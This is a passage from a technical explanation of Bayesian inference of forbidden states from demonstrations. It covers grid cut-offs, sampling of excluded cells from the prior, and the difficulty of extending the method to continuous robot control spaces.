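The cut-off needs care because a cell can become relevant when other cells are forbidden. D in the three-route example matters more when A is forbidden. Many long routes may also have a noticeable effect together, even if each one is improbable. A user can check the cut-off by flipping some excluded cells in a few stored samples. If the likelihood hardly changes, the restriction is safe.

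For a corner-to-corner trip on an open board, this method excludes nothing, because every cell is on at least one shortest route. Many of the indicators still have little effect, but distance alone doesn't show which ones.

The excluded cells may still be forbidden. The planner can treat them as allowed when scoring the demonstrations, since their status barely affects the score, but their marginals should stay at the prior. If the prior treats cells as independent, the user can complete each stored sample by drawing the missing indicators from the prior. If each cell has a prior probability of 0.05 of being forbidden, a new route through 20 excluded cells has a 36% chance of being entirely allowed, whereas a program that stored zeros for those cells would report 100%.

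If the prior links neighbouring cells, for example because it favours walls, evidence about an included cell also affects its excluded neighbours. The program then has to draw the excluded cells' indicators conditional on the sampled ones.

### Continuous spaces

When positions and speeds can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many states, so it's impossible to list an indicator for each one. A single indicator would also have no effect on behaviour, because an agent moving across a plane can avoid one forbidden point by shifting its path very slightly, losing almost no reward. Demonstrations therefore can't show whether that point is forbidden. They can only provide information about regions large enough to require a detour.

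A user can create such regions by dividing each variable into intervals and treating each combination of intervals as one state. This is feasible for a pendulum with two or four variables, which would have 100 or 10,000 states at ten intervals per variable. But the simulated robots in Liu and colleagues' survey have many more variables, with 18 for HalfCheetah and 113 for Ant. Even with two intervals per variable, Ant would have about 10³⁴ states.

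More computing power would not solve the shortage of evidence at that scale. Papadimitriou and Brown's tests on these robots used 200 trajectories of 500 steps each, which can visit at most 100,000 cells. The indicators for nearly all the other cells would stay at the prior unless the model assumed some connection between cells.

Methods for continuous spaces therefore assume something about the shape of the forbidden region. For HalfCheetah and Ant, Papadimitriou and Brown's sampler infers only the position of one boundary along the track, one indicator and one penalty. This makes the number of other variables almost irrelevant, but only because a person has already chosen the right axis and the form of the boundary. (Their printed pseudocode would never update the position. It reaches that step only when the iteration number is both a multiple of f and one more than a multiple of f, so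 a program needs a different schedule.)

Another option is to use affine constraints, which have flat boundaries because they limit a weighted sum of the variables. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that searches for the affine constraints under which the demonstrated paths come closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimum. In simulations, it inferred less conservative constraints than a baseline, with comparable safety guarantees.

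More flexible methods use a neural network or a Gaussian process, in which nearby states usually have similar values. The variational method described earlier is one of them, but it can't represent "either x or y is forbidden". Liu and colleagues describe extending BICRL itself to continuous domains as an open problem.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* solves part of this problem. Each function sampled from its Gaussian process is a complete constraint, so the samples can show how the status of one place depends on that of another. But it assumes deterministic dynamics and demonstrations that are at least locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve them. BICRL allows for random transitions and imperfect demonstrators, and a continuous version would need to allow for them too.
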